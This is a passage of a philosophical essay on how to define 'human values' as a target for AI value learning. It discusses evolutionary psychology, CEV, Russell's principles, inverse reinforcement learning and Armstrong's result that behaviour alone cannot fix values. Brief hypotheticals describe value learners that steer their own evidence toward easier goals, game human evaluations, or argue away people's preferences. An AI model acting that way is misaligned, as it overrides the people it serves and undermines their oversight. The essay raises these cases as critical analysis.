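RogerDearnaley does not discuss Machery, so this comparison is not his. Machery's first condition is that most humans have the trait. The definition in the post doesn't require this, but RogerDearnaley explains in a comment on the post that he means the values the great majority agree on because they share the same genetic adaptations. His definition doesn't cover values on which people disagree.

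This addition matters if, for instance, women and men evolved different preferences about partners. The original definition includes both sets of preferences because both are adaptations, whereas Machery leaves out traits that come in a male and a female form. With the comment added, the definition probably leaves out those preferences too. RogerDearnaley would also include an evolved tendency to develop different values after different upbringings. He leaves open what to do about the few people whose genes may give them different values.

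On the second condition, RogerDearnaley is stricter than Machery, because he requires an adaptation, while Machery also accepts traits that evolved in other ways. For example, the liking for flowers may have spread because flowers showed our ancestors where they would later find food. In that case it is an adaptation, and both definitions include it. But it may instead be a side effect of colour vision that evolved for finding ripe fruit. Machery's definition would then still include it and RogerDearnaley's would not, even though people would like flowers just as much.

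Machery's version looks better here. A city planner who wants to please people should plant flowers whichever story is true, and should also cater to a preference that became common by chance in a small population of our ancestors.

The restriction to adaptations does have one advantage, which is that it gives us a rule for choosing between descriptions of a trait. Ramsey asked how to choose between describing a student's feeling as shame and describing it as shame about school results. Under the restriction, we can choose the description that explains why the trait spread. Shame may have spread because it helped people keep the good opinion of their companions, which had nothing to do with school results, so we would describe the feeling as shame. Machery's account has no such rule, because it includes by-products, which need not have helped anyone.

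This rule often gives no answer, because two things that went together in the past can now occur separately. The man in the bar could be said to have inherited a preference for clear skin or for fertile women. Clear skin was a good sign of fertility among his ancestors, so either description could explain why the preference spread. Today make-up can make skin look clear whether or not a woman is fertile, and a system designed to help him would have to know which he cares about. The sensible answer is that he likes how she looks, but we know this from his psychology and not from the history of his species.

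The problem is more serious for fairness. RogerDearnaley says that evolved fairness covers every member of one's social group, and trade now links billions of people into a single group, so fairness covers the whole species and to some extent our pets. A commenter replied that people evolved to care about "my tribe" and that universal concern is a late and strange development. By RogerDearnaley's own account, our ancestors lived in tribes of around 50 to 100 people. In a tribe that size, being fair to your group, whoever is in it, would have led to much the same behaviour as being fair to the hundred people around you. The two rules have very different consequences now, and a value learner could not choose between them on the basis of which one helped our ancestors survive.

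### Mammalian values and innate drives

If history doesn't settle what an evolved preference is a preference for, the brain might. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) made the earliest detailed proposal along these lines. It divides human values into three parts: the values we share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history.

The mammalian part of the proposal relies on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who list seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each has its own typical behaviour and its own brain regions, though the regions for play are less certain. Care, for example, involves tenderness towards offspring and the hormone oxytocin, while panic is what a young animal feels when it loses its mother. Panksepp and Biven place the circuits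 that produce these feelings mainly below the neocortex, which is especially large in humans.

Sarma and Hay treated these systems as a starting point for learning human values, not as the values themselves. They noted that an AI that learns from behaviour needs some initial assumptions, and that better ones would let it learn from fewer examples and do less damage while learning. They described a household robot that works out that the family dog is nutritious and cooks it. A robot that assumed from the start that mammals form attachments would at least suspect that the family was fond of the dog. But a robot could infer little about a particular person's values from the seven systems alone. As Sarma and Hay observed, some animals on a farm are both companions and food, and the robot could not work out from a farmer's capacity for care which ones she is willing to eat.

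In this role, mammalian values are part of the method rather than the target, and the robot can correct wrong initial assumptions by watching the family. But elsewhere in the paper, Sarma and Hay describe desirable behaviour in an AI system as mammalian values combined with the system's own cognition. They say the cultural part of human values might then develop in the system, though not necessarily. This proposal is much riskier because it would allow the system to discard whatever people value for cultural reasons. The paper's case is stronger if we keep to the first proposal.

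They also hoped that a shared mammalian foundation would make human conflicts easier to resolve. For example, one friend may want Indian food for the spice and another Italian for the noodles, in which case a Thai restaurant could satisfy both. Some political disputes may be like this. But two people who fully understand two possible futures may still prefer different ones, and there may be no third that satisfies both.

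More recent work focuses on individual drives. On LessWrong, Steven Byrnes published a sketch of the neuroscience of human social instincts in 2024 and, in 2025, three hypotheses about what triggers sexual attraction. This kind of research could help with the man in the bar, because we would learn more about what he wants from knowing what triggers his attraction than from knowing why his ancestors evolved it. It would also let a designer target an innate drive without first proving that it is an adaptation.

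Still, a drive may be much simpler than the values that develop from it. In the discussion *Could you clarify what you mean by values not being "hack after evolutionary hack"?*, a defender of shard theory argues that human values are less like adaptations than like things people learn from simple signals in the brain. On this theory, evolution might supply something as basic as pleasure at a smiling face, and a child's loyalty to her friends would develop from years of such rewards. RogerDearnaley's definition would then exclude the loyalty from the target, because only the pleasure would be an adaptation. The dispute depends on how much detail the genes specify, which neither side has established, and the shard theorist admits to having read little evolutionary psychology.

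Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* avoids this difficulty by defining human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate of how much reward to expect. On this definition, the child's loyalty could count as a value wherever it came from. The definition is still psychological, but it describes how values work in a person's mind rather than how her species acquired them.

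### Five values derived from survival

In *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, Betty Li Hou and Brian Patrick Green ask what humans must do collectively to continue to exist, rather than which preferences evolved. They even claim that humans lack the detailed instincts of other creatures and need culture to replace them. The values they identify are survival, existence across generations, society, education and truth. A person may remain childless or live alone, but a population in which everyone did so would die out.

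Hou and Green defend the list by asking what would happen if humans valued the opposite. If humans sought extinction and succeeded, nobody would be left to value anything, so Hou and Green conclude that valuing extinction amounts to valuing not valuing, which is absurd. This doesn't quite work. Wanting humanity to die out is terrible, but it is no more self-contradictory than a smoker wanting to stop wanting cigarettes. The argument shows that humans need the things on the list to go on valuing anything, and most people do want humanity to survive. It does not show that humans value education and truth for their own sake, or how to trade one value against another.

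The list also leaves much undecided, as the paper acknowledges when it calls for more specific principles beneath it. Futures A and B could both contain thriving families, good schools and honest newspapers, and so could a society in which nobody ever planted a flower.

### Is the evolved target well defined?

RogerDearnaley calls his definition "well defined", but earlier in the same post he says that human moral intuitions are "not a clean well-defined mathematical object". He also concedes that quite a lot of evolutionary psychology consists of "plausible just-so-hypotheses", which are much easier to think of than to test.

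These remarks conflict less than they seem to. Bostrom's envelope has definite contents while it is sealed, and a preference can likewise have a definite evolutionary history that nobody has discovered. RogerDearnaley expects that discovering these histories would require more or less completing evolutionary psychology for humans, and probably neurology and psychology as well. He suggests that researchers could use ordinary psychological experiments, study the genetic basis of values, and perhaps one day simulate human evolution on a computer. If these methods can work, our present ignorance is a reason for more research and not an objection to the target.

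It also matters little that the target is imprecise. He accepts that some utility functions only barely fit human intuitions and would satisfy some people but not others. A designer could avoid those and choose one that fits easily.

Fairness poses a different problem. If fairness to one's group and fairness to one's neighbours explain the evolution of fairness equally well, then we could not tell which of them is the human value even from a complete record of human evolution. RogerDearnaley fills this gap in the definition by taking the group to be all of humanity. That may well be right, but it is a choice about what to aim at rather than a finding about evolution.

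The proposal works best for values such as not wanting everyone to die, about which he says evolutionary psychology already makes very clear predictions. But a value learner could identify such values without the theory, by asking people. Evolutionary theory would explain the values and might help predict what people will want in unfamiliar circumstances.

The definition matters most for widespread preferences that may or may not be adaptations, and the evidence about these is usually weak. An AI system that did the research could remove such a preference from the target by finding a convincing argument that it was only a by-product, and few people would know enough to dispute the argument. If the liking for flowers were removed this way, gardeners would have good reason to object even if the argument were correct.

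## Using the concept of human nature without analysing it

The second response to the argument is to deny premise (3), the claim that a value's place in human nature is a fixed fact only if human nature has a naturalistic analysis. People manage with many concepts they cannot analyse. They could tell funny jokes from unfunny ones long before anyone proposed a theory of humour, and there is still no agreed theory. Gardeners who objected to losing their flowers would likewise be relying on a concept of human values that few of them could define, and on this response they are entitled to do so. If the concept of human nature works in a similar way, a designer could perhaps use it to set a target and leave the analysis to philosophers.

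### Nathan's indicator concept

In *The Quest for Human Nature*, the philosopher Marco Nathan (2024) claims that we need the concept of human nature and that no scientific analysis of it can succeed. He rejects analyses that identify human nature with innate traits, genetically determined traits, or the traits that a field guide to our species would list. He also argues that disputes about race, gender, disability and the use of technology to enhance people cannot begin without some idea of human nature.

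He avoids the problem by saying that the concept has a different job from the one the analyses give it. He borrows Michel Foucault's term "epistemological indicator" for concepts that "delineate a set of explananda without any pretense of explaining them", a phrase Lewens quotes from the book. Explananda are things that need explaining. On this view, calling shame part of human nature puts it on a list of things about humans that somebody should explain, and the explanation may come from biology, psychology or history.

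Research on everyday thinking gives Nathan some support. In *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature*, Stotz and Griffiths describe experiments they ran with Machery and other collaborators on how people think about animals' natures. People expect a trait that belongs to an animal's nature to be hard to change through upbringing, to be typical of the species, and to serve a purpose. But a trait can have any one of these features without the others.

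Stotz and Griffiths compare the everyday idea of human nature to the everyday idea of heat. How hot something feels depends on its temperature, how much heat it holds and how well it conducts heat, which is why a metal spoon left in the sun feels hotter than a wooden one beside it. Defining "hot" by temperature alone would leave out part of what people respond to. Nathan could argue that each analysis of human nature also leaves something out. Stotz and Griffiths, however, conclude that scientists should move beyond the everyday idea of human nature, as physicists did with heat.

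Nathan also has a general argument, based on supervenience, that no analysis could succeed. A higher-level property supervenes on lower-level properties if it can't change unless they do, although they can change while it stays the same. For example, the fragility of a glass supervenes on its physical structure. The glass can't become tougher unless its structure changes, but a glass with a slightly different structure may be just as fragile.

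According to Nathan, we can always redescribe such a property in lower-level terms, which explains more but loses the generality that made the concept useful. His example is evolutionary fitness. Once a biologist has recorded that a bird ate one moth and that another escaped because of its camouflage, she can explain what happened without the word "fitness". Nathan thinks human nature would disappear from our explanations in the same way, and writes that by analysing it "we thereby dissolve it".

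Lewens replies that solubility also supervenes on lower-level facts, yet we can define it informatively as the disposition to dissolve in a suitable liquid. Nathan himself mentions that fitness could be defined as an organism's propensity to survive and reproduce. Supervenience shows only that we can't define these properties by picking out a single arrangement of lower-level facts. Nathan's argument therefore doesn't rule out a good high-level definition of human nature.

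This reply succeeds, and it leaves open whether human nature has a definition. But a value learner would also need a way to test claims that use the undefined concept, as the solubility example helps to show. A cook who has never tried to define "soluble" can test whether a powder is soluble by stirring it into water, and she may find that she was wrong. Nathan offers no comparable test for human nature. Suppose one AI system classifies the liking for flowers as a human value and another classifies it as something else. Both classifications are consistent with the view that the liking needs explaining, so the indicator concept gives us no reason to believe one system over the other.

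Lewens also doubts that the disputes Nathan describes need the concept of human nature. We can ask whether lengthening people's attention spans would be wise without asking whether it would change human nature. The narrower question is often better, because it matters a great deal whether the plan is to edit embryos' genes or to make more instructive children's television. Nathan argues that campaigns for racial and gender equality, at least, need some notion of a humanity that everyone shares. Lewens answers that an indicator concept doesn't guarantee that everyone shares anything, and that Nathan doesn't explain how we could learn much about justice from something minimal enough to be found in every human.

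### Mameli's channel between knowledge and projects

Like Nathan, Matteo Mameli rejects many of the proposed analyses but keeps the concept. In *Why Human Nature Matters* (2024), he argues that ideas about human nature help shape how people live and organise their societies. He calls the concept a "channel of communication", meaning that it carries what we know about humans to people deciding what to do. For instance, if psychologists found that infants need the steady company of a few adults, anyone planning a nursery would want to know.

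Mameli does offer a loose definition of human nature, which Lewens quotes, as "all our important phenotypic traits and differences". A phenotypic trait is any characteristic an organism actually has, as opposed to the genes it carries. A trait is important if it matters to scientific theories about humans or to conversations about their future. Infants' need for company would qualify, but the average shape of an earlobe probably would not.

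This definition includes much that Machery's leaves out. An important trait may belong to a minority, come from culture, or be recent, and it need not be good. Mameli rejects the idea that human nature consists of whatever belongs to an ideal way of being human, because the concept would then only reflect people's ambitions. Someone planning a peace settlement needs to know about the human tendency to take revenge, even if she wishes people would lose it.

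Mameli also suggests that common humanity might be something for people to construct. The important traits may be those that everyone could plausibly develop with the right surroundings and institutions, even if many people lack them now. Literacy would be an example, since most humans who ever lived could not read but nearly all could have learned.

On this account, human nature changes as people change their circumstances and themselves, which makes the demand for a fixed target seem less reasonable. A changing target can still be definite, but Mameli's notion of importance depends on people's projects, so a system would have to know what people are trying to achieve before it could tell which traits belong to human nature. It therefore couldn't use human nature to discover those aims.

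Construction creates a further danger, because a powerful system could make its own estimates come true. For example, if it predicted that everyone would love chess if they went to the right schools, and it also ran the schools, it could bring this about. Petersen describes a related fault, "thinkful wishing". It is the reverse of wishful thinking, because we adjust our wants to suit the facts, like someone who decides that the grapes she can't reach are probably sour. He cites a result by Everitt and Hutter that one kind of value learner has an incentive to steer its evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy. Mameli presumably means that people construct their common humanity through politics. If so, people have good reason to stop an AI system from constructing it for them.

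Lewens accepts that we need a channel of this kind but doubts that we must call it "human nature". "The human condition" might do as well, and would be less likely to suggest something fixed inside each person. The choice of words matters if a machine learns its concepts from what people write. Stotz and Griffiths report that English speakers now express the old idea of an animal's nature by saying that a trait is "in the DNA". A system that learned the concept from such speakers might well also learn to assume that typical traits are hard to change and serve a purpose.

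### Reference by examples

Neither Nathan nor Mameli gives a value learner a way to check whether a particular value is human. Examples could define the target instead. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that many ordinary words get their reference this way. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and they were talking about the same stuff that chemists later analysed.

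In Kripke's account, which deRosset (2011) summarises in course notes, people first attach a word to something by pointing at it or describing it, then pass the word from speaker to speaker. The initial description does not define the word. Someone might introduce "water" as the name of the liquid in a certain lake, and the word would still apply to water if the lake dried up.

Putnam (1973) imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes and seas contain a liquid that people can't distinguish from water under normal conditions but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that the local word "water" meant the same as theirs, but would change their minds when they discovered the formula. In Putnam's view, what our word refers to depends on what the samples around us are made of, whether or not we know it.

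People could also use the concept of gold before they could analyse it. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam imagines a metal that passes every test for gold that Archimedes had. If Archimedes saw it separate into two metals when melted, he would begin to doubt that it was gold, although he knew no modern chemistry. Putnam thinks that if we then told him how its structure differs from gold's, he would agree that it wasn't gold.

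A designer could try to teach an AI system human values by showing it clear cases, such as parents comforting their children and friends keeping promises, and telling it that human values are whatever has the same underlying nature as these. Neither the designer nor the system would need to know in advance what that nature is.

But water does have an analysis, which ancient speakers hadn't found. They could still refer to water because there was something for chemists to discover. So the comparison supports only the claim that a designer can aim at human nature before anyone has analysed it, which is weaker than denying premise (3). If the sceptics are right and there is no analysis to find, then nothing about human values corresponds to H₂O.

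Putnam recognises that examples don't always share a hidden structure. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have the same texture but very different chemistry. The known cases of tuberculosis have a common cause, but some other diseases have turned out to be only clusters of symptoms. Putnam says that if the samples of something have too many different structures, superficial characteristics, rather than hidden structure, determine what the word applies to.

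Human values are probably more like these diseases than like water. Panksepp and Biven assigned tenderness towards offspring and the urge to play to separate emotional systems, and neither system explains much about why most people now condemn slavery. If so, a value learner would have to rely on superficial similarities, which is how Soares's imagined system went wrong with its examples of happy people.

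Someone also has to decide which similarities count. Putnam says that this depends on our interests even for water, since the word may mean the pure chemical in one context and the stuff in Lake Michigan in another. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth makes sense only if substances have essences, and that this assumption does not fit the way scientists classify things. If that is right, examples may not be enough to settle what counts as water, let alone what counts as a human value.

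### A target defined by a procedure

A designer who can't say what human values are may still be able to say how to work them out. The contents of Bostrom's envelope were definite because he had written them down, but a calculation can have an equally definite result before anyone carries it out.

Petersen points out that people often start with goals that are too abstract to act on and gradually make them more specific. He cites Aristotle's remark that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude until someone gives a clearer account of it. We could say that Scrooge, in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, wanted to be happy all along and found out that hoarding money was the wrong way to do it. Petersen thinks we make such discoveries by looking for the best overall fit among our wants and beliefs, any of which we may have to revise. He compares this to trying different seating plans for a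 wedding to find the most convivial one.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar procedure to humanity as a whole. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system should work out what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up farther together. The system would follow these wishes only where they converge and fit together, and it would extrapolate and interpret them as we would want.

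Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does not require an analysis of human nature. It requires a way to identify whose wishes to extrapolate, but descent is enough to do this for everyone alive today. CEV also handles the example of flowers well, because the system has no reason to discount people's liking for flowers if they would still want them after learning that this liking was only a by-product of colour vision.

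But CEV gives an answer only where people's extrapolated wishes converge, and greater knowledge might not make them do so. Petersen tells the story of the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Petersen imagines that Raiffa and his wife scored the two universities like this:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
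| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

If they give the three considerations weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins 67 to 61. If they use 3, 3 and 4 instead, Columbia wins 69 to 61. Suppose Raiffa prefers the first set of weights and his wife the second. They agree on every score, so their disagreement doesn't come from a mistake about the universities that better information could correct. They might come to agree on the weights after thinking for longer or living together for longer, and CEV relies on something like this happening across humanity.

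Facts about human nature would help us predict how often people's extrapolated volitions would converge. Convergence is more likely if Tooby and Cosmides are right about specialised mental circuits. We could therefore use a list of common evolved traits, such as Machery's, to help estimate how much CEV would deliver, even though the list plays no part in defining the target.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that people may differ in how they reflect on their values as well as in the values they start with. Two people with the same initial values could reason carefully and still reach different conclusions, each satisfied with their own. Yudkowsky's proposal leaves the method of extrapolation to our extrapolated wishes, but this helps only if people would converge on a method.

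### Concepts learned from language and judgement

Most people learn what "cruel" means by hearing others use the word and being corrected when they misuse it. A language model can learn it in a partly similar way, from a vast amount of human writing and from people's ratings of its answers. A designer could then tell the model to avoid cruelty without having a definition of it.

Anthropic takes this approach in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" there in their ordinary sense and doesn't give them a technical definition. That seems wise, because any definition of "good" short enough to write down would probably work less well than the ordinary word.

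The difficulty comes with unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, compares it to a problem philosophers often face. A philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief and then test this on an odd case, such as someone who looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. She revises her theory, her intuitions, or both until they fit together. An AI system that has learned "honest" or "harmless" from ordinary examples will also have to decide how such words apply in situations nobody anticipated.

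Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend our concepts to new cases. For example, people with the same moral principles may disagree about whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments, because they extend those principles differently. We may still care a great deal that an AI system extends our concepts as we would, even if we couldn't say how we do it. He therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He expects that very advanced systems will be able to do it, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to.

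This gives the third route a different target from the text the system learns from. What people have written about honesty is evidence of how they would apply the word after thinking it over, and the system's estimate is right if it matches that considered use. In ethics, the evidence runs out quickly. Carlsmith notes that a forecaster can check old predictions against what happened, but an ethicist can at best find that people came to agree, which doesn't show they were right.

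He doesn't think the match must be perfect. A system might have a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and still be honest in every case that matters. Recognising that killing everyone is bad doesn't take subtle philosophy, and a well-behaved system can often ask when it is unsure. A system that merely stays within the bounds of honesty is also less likely to seek out strange cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

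These points are reassuring about most concepts, but Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, while emotional rhetoric may or may not be. A system that can predict exactly how its listeners will react would face doubtful cases all the time. It can't always settle them by asking people, because it may know that they will say yes to one wording of the question and no to another. To ask fairly, it would already have to know what counts as manipulation.

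Carlsmith suggests training systems on good examples of people extending a concept while making a real decision, and using AI systems to help evaluate reasoning that people find hard to judge. A commenter on the essay replied that human evaluations may not be safe when a much more capable system is trying to score well on them. The commenter also argued that people disagree so much that many of their ways of doing philosophy must be wrong. Designers would then have to impose one tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce them all, and neither option is attractive. This is a serious objection to the hope that "human-like" describes a single way of reasoning, and Carlsmith largely concedes it, since he leaves open which humans a system should resemble.

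### A case that past examples do not settle

An invented case shows how much the three routes leave undecided. Suppose an AI system runs the elections in a town of 1,000 adults. It has learned from the history of elections that people value having an equal say in how their community is run. One resident, Ann, then has 1,200 working copies of her mind made. The copies run on computers, remember her childhood as their own and agree with her about almost everything, and they ask to vote.

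The system has two ways of extending what it has learned:

- Every adult mind gets one vote.
- Every adult who was born and grew up separately gets one vote, and any copies share it with the original.

Both rules fit every past example equally well, because every adult mind so far has belonged to someone who was born and grew up separately. Ann and her copies now have a majority under the first rule, with 1,201 of 2,200 votes, but under the second they share one vote out of 1,000.

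Archimedes could resolve his doubts about the strange metal by melting it. The system has no similar test, since the townspeople could know exactly how the copies work and still disagree about whether the copies should vote. The ordinary meaning of "equal say" doesn't help either, because people have only used the phrase in cases where the two rules agree. Carlsmith suggests that a borderline case often matters less because it is borderline, but control of the town depends on how this one is decided.

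CEV might do better, because most people, on reflection, would probably not want anyone to be able to take over a town by copying herself. But the procedure has to start with a list of the people whose wishes count, and somebody must decide whether the copies are on it. Everyone alive today can be included because they have human parents, but it isn't clear that a copy on a computer does. The system could ask the town, but it would first have to decide whether to ask 1,000 residents or 2,200.

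A naturalistic analysis would not settle the matter either. People may well have an evolved sense of fairness, but none of our ancestors could copy themselves, so natural selection never favoured one rule over the other. This counts against premise (3), because people can usually tell what is fair in familiar cases without an analysis of human nature, and in Ann's case they would still have to decide what is fair even if they had such an analysis. Ann's case also casts some doubt on premise (1), because there may be no fixed fact about which rule is the human one until people have decided.

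The system should at least detect that its two rules now disagree, and avoid handing over control of the town based on a guess. It could keep the existing electoral roll while people argue about the copies. But even that delay would favour the original 1,000 voters, who would keep running the town in the meantime.

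## Learning particular people's values without a theory of human nature

The third response denies premise (2), the claim that a value is human because of its place in human nature. On this view, the word "human" in "human values" only indicates whose values we mean. An official who counts the votes of Canadians needs a list of Canadians and an honest count, but she doesn't need a theory of the Canadian character. A value learner would likewise need to know who is human, which ancestry settles for nearly everyone, and then find out what each person values. If a man in Toronto wants above all to finish his model of the city's tram network, that counts as a human value, even if few people share it.

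Premise (1) causes no trouble here, because there is a fact about what each person values, and the learner's estimate can match it. Designers would still have to decide how to combine billions of people's preferences, but that is a separate problem.

### Russell's proposal

The best-known version of this view comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) lists the three principles for beneficial machines from his book *Human Compatible*. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

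*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, says Russell wants these principles to replace the usual practice of writing a reward function for a machine to maximise. The uncertainty matters because a machine that is sure of its objective has no reason to ask questions or accept correction. The machine learns from behaviour because people can't always say what they want. The host of the Preposterous Universe podcast suggests in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* that we may not even know what we want, but that a machine might work it out by watching us.

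The three principles don't mention human nature. A machine could follow them by keeping a separate estimate of what each person wants, and it could start without assuming that any two people want the same thing.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

The main technique for learning preferences from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Russell formalised in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high reward, whereas IRL infers the reward function from observed behaviour. For example, an IRL system might observe an experienced driver and estimate how she weighs speed against her passengers' comfort.

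The simplest IRL systems assume that people behave optimally. Even then, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling all the rewards doesn't change which actions are best. Other ambiguities matter, but more observation can resolve them. A commuter who always takes the bus may like buses or may only dislike paying for parking, and a system could find out which by observing her where parking is free.

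Since people often make mistakes, many IRL systems assume Boltzmann rationality instead of perfect rationality. On this model, a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. She usually picks the better of two options but sometimes picks the worse one, especially when their values are close. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this model fits several sets of human data better than perfect rationality does, but goes wrong when people make the same mistake repeatedly.

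### What there is to learn about one person

Before a system can learn what someone wants, its designer has to decide what kind of fact about that person to look for. The DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Suppose Tom vows every morning to stop eating cake and eats a slice every night. He has told the AI assistant that does his shopping never to buy cake again.

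| Target | What the assistant follows | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What Tom literally told it | Refuse to buy his daughter a birthday cake |
| Expressed intentions | What he meant | Buy the birthday cake but no others |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | Keep buying cake |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if rational and informed | Buy a small cake on Saturdays |
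| Interests | What is objectively good for him | Follow his doctor's advice on sugar |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines this | Leave alone any cake he buys himself |

The assistant can learn about Tom's revealed preferences by watching him shop and eat. Gabriel points out that this is reliable only for choices people face, so the assistant would learn little about what Tom wants in an emergency. People also prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or giving too little weight to the future. Using informed preferences avoids many of these problems, but the assistant then has to judge which of Tom's choices are mistakes and correct for them.

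Interests depend most on what humans have in common. Gabriel says the most widespread accounts of well-being include things like health, nutrition, shelter, education and social relationships, and that people disagree less about these than about what it is rational to want. A designer who chose interests as the target would therefore want to know some general facts about human needs. But the assistant would still have to learn about Tom, who may be diabetic or care more about his Friday dinners with friends than about living to ninety.

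### Four explanations of Tom's cake

It is hard to say which of Tom's choices are mistakes, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards applies to him too. Tom's behaviour here is vowing in the morning and eating cake at night, and at least four pairs of planner and reward explain it. Any action not in the table gets a reward of 0.

| Planner | Reward | How to help Tom |
|---|---|---|
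| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | +1 for vowing, +1 for eating cake | Buy more cake |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for vowing, −1 for eating cake | Stop him doing either |
| Indifferent: vows and eats cake whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing helps |
| Weak-willed: follows the reward in the morning and his appetite at night | +1 for vowing, +1 for leaving the cake | Keep cake out of the house |

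Most people would choose the last explanation, but all four predict the same behaviour, so the assistant can't choose between them by watching Tom for longer. Asking him doesn't help either, because what he says is also behaviour. On the first explanation, for example, Tom says he wants to stop, and he says it because he enjoys saying it.

Another explanation reverses both Tom's reward in the weak-willed explanation and the way his planner responds to it. In this version, Tom dislikes making vows and would rather eat the cake than leave it. In the morning he does whatever he wants least, so he vows, and at night he does what he wants most, so he eats the cake. The two reversals cancel out, so his behavior is the same.

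### Why simplicity does not choose the right explanation

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails when simplicity means a short computer program. They begin by comparing any successful explanation of Tom with a plain description of what he does.

A programmer who has a planner and a reward that fit Tom can produce a description of his behaviour by adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of his behaviour. Given that description, she can also produce a pair that fits by adding two short instructions. The reward function is "give 1 to whatever Tom does and 0 to everything else", and the planner is "take the action with the highest reward". This rational explanation is hardly longer than the description,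 so it is one of the shortest explanations possible. The same reasoning works for the anti-rational and indifferent explanations.

A learner that favours simplicity typically halves an explanation's starting weight for every extra bit of program. If the weak-willed explanation were 20 bits longer than the rational one, it would start with about a millionth of the rational one's weight. That ratio would never change, because the two explanations predict the same evidence. The mirror image of the weak-willed explanation would be about as long as the original, since a programmer only has to add or remove two minus signs.

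Armstrong and Mindermann have less certain grounds for thinking that the sensible explanation really is longer. They argue that it has to include a lot of detail about people's errors. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of someone's choices would have to specify how strong such effects are for her. It would also depend on who was judging her. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. Some change their minds after hearing the arguments.

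Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their case is a conjecture, but the main difficulty doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible explanation were exactly as short as the absurd ones, a preference for short explanations would not single it out. Another limitation is that the proof measures simplicity by program length. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a plainer presentation of the result, writes that the proof does not clearly extend to the other ways in which machine learning favours simple models, though he finds it suggestive. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch an argument that also counting a program's running time would not solve the problem.

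Armstrong's proof shows that behaviour and simplicity are not enough to identify a person's values. It doesn't show that humans have no values unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality, as his post claims at the start. Tom may have definite wants that can't be identified from his behaviour. The result also isn't a problem for a system that only has to predict or imitate Tom, since it could use any of the four explanations.

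The proof also leaves open what we could learn from the thinking that leads to a person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. She makes the same choice either way, but her reasoning differs. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money, whereas if she judges them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad, she wants to flatter him. They warn that this works only if we know what each step in her thinking represents. That is easy in a program with helpfully named variables and much harder in a brain.

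### Are a few obvious assumptions enough?

The natural reply is that nobody believes Tom is anti-rational, so we should tell the learner that people mostly pursue what they want. A commenter on Armstrong's post, for example, thought that one of his own choices was enough to reject both the anti-rational and the indifferent explanations. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. The anti-rational explanation implies that he wanted to stab himself, and the indifferent one implies that he didn't care.

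Armstrong replied that any one absurd reward function is easy to reject, but that enormous numbers of others remain, many simpler than the right one. The commenter answered that each such test rejects a large share of the bad candidates. They did not settle how many tests would be enough. Armstrong said that nobody had yet spelled out the obvious assumptions in enough detail to make IRL work, and that he was trying to.

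The sandwich example rules out explanations in which people are perverse or indifferent, but the cake example is harder because Tom could be a rational man who likes both cake and making vows. *Reward learning summary* describes a more precise proposal, called an evolutionary prior, which gives more weight to planners that would earn more reward on average across randomly chosen reward functions.

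Suppose Tom faces one choice in the morning and one at night, each between two actions, and we draw every action's reward at random between −1 and 1. A rational planner earns 1/3 per choice on average, an indifferent one earns 0, and an anti-rational one earns −1/3. A planner that is rational in the morning and ignores the reward at night averages 1/6. The prior therefore counts against both explanations that the sandwich excluded, but it ranks the rational explanation above the weak-willed one. We need another assumption to conclude that Tom would rather not eat the cake.

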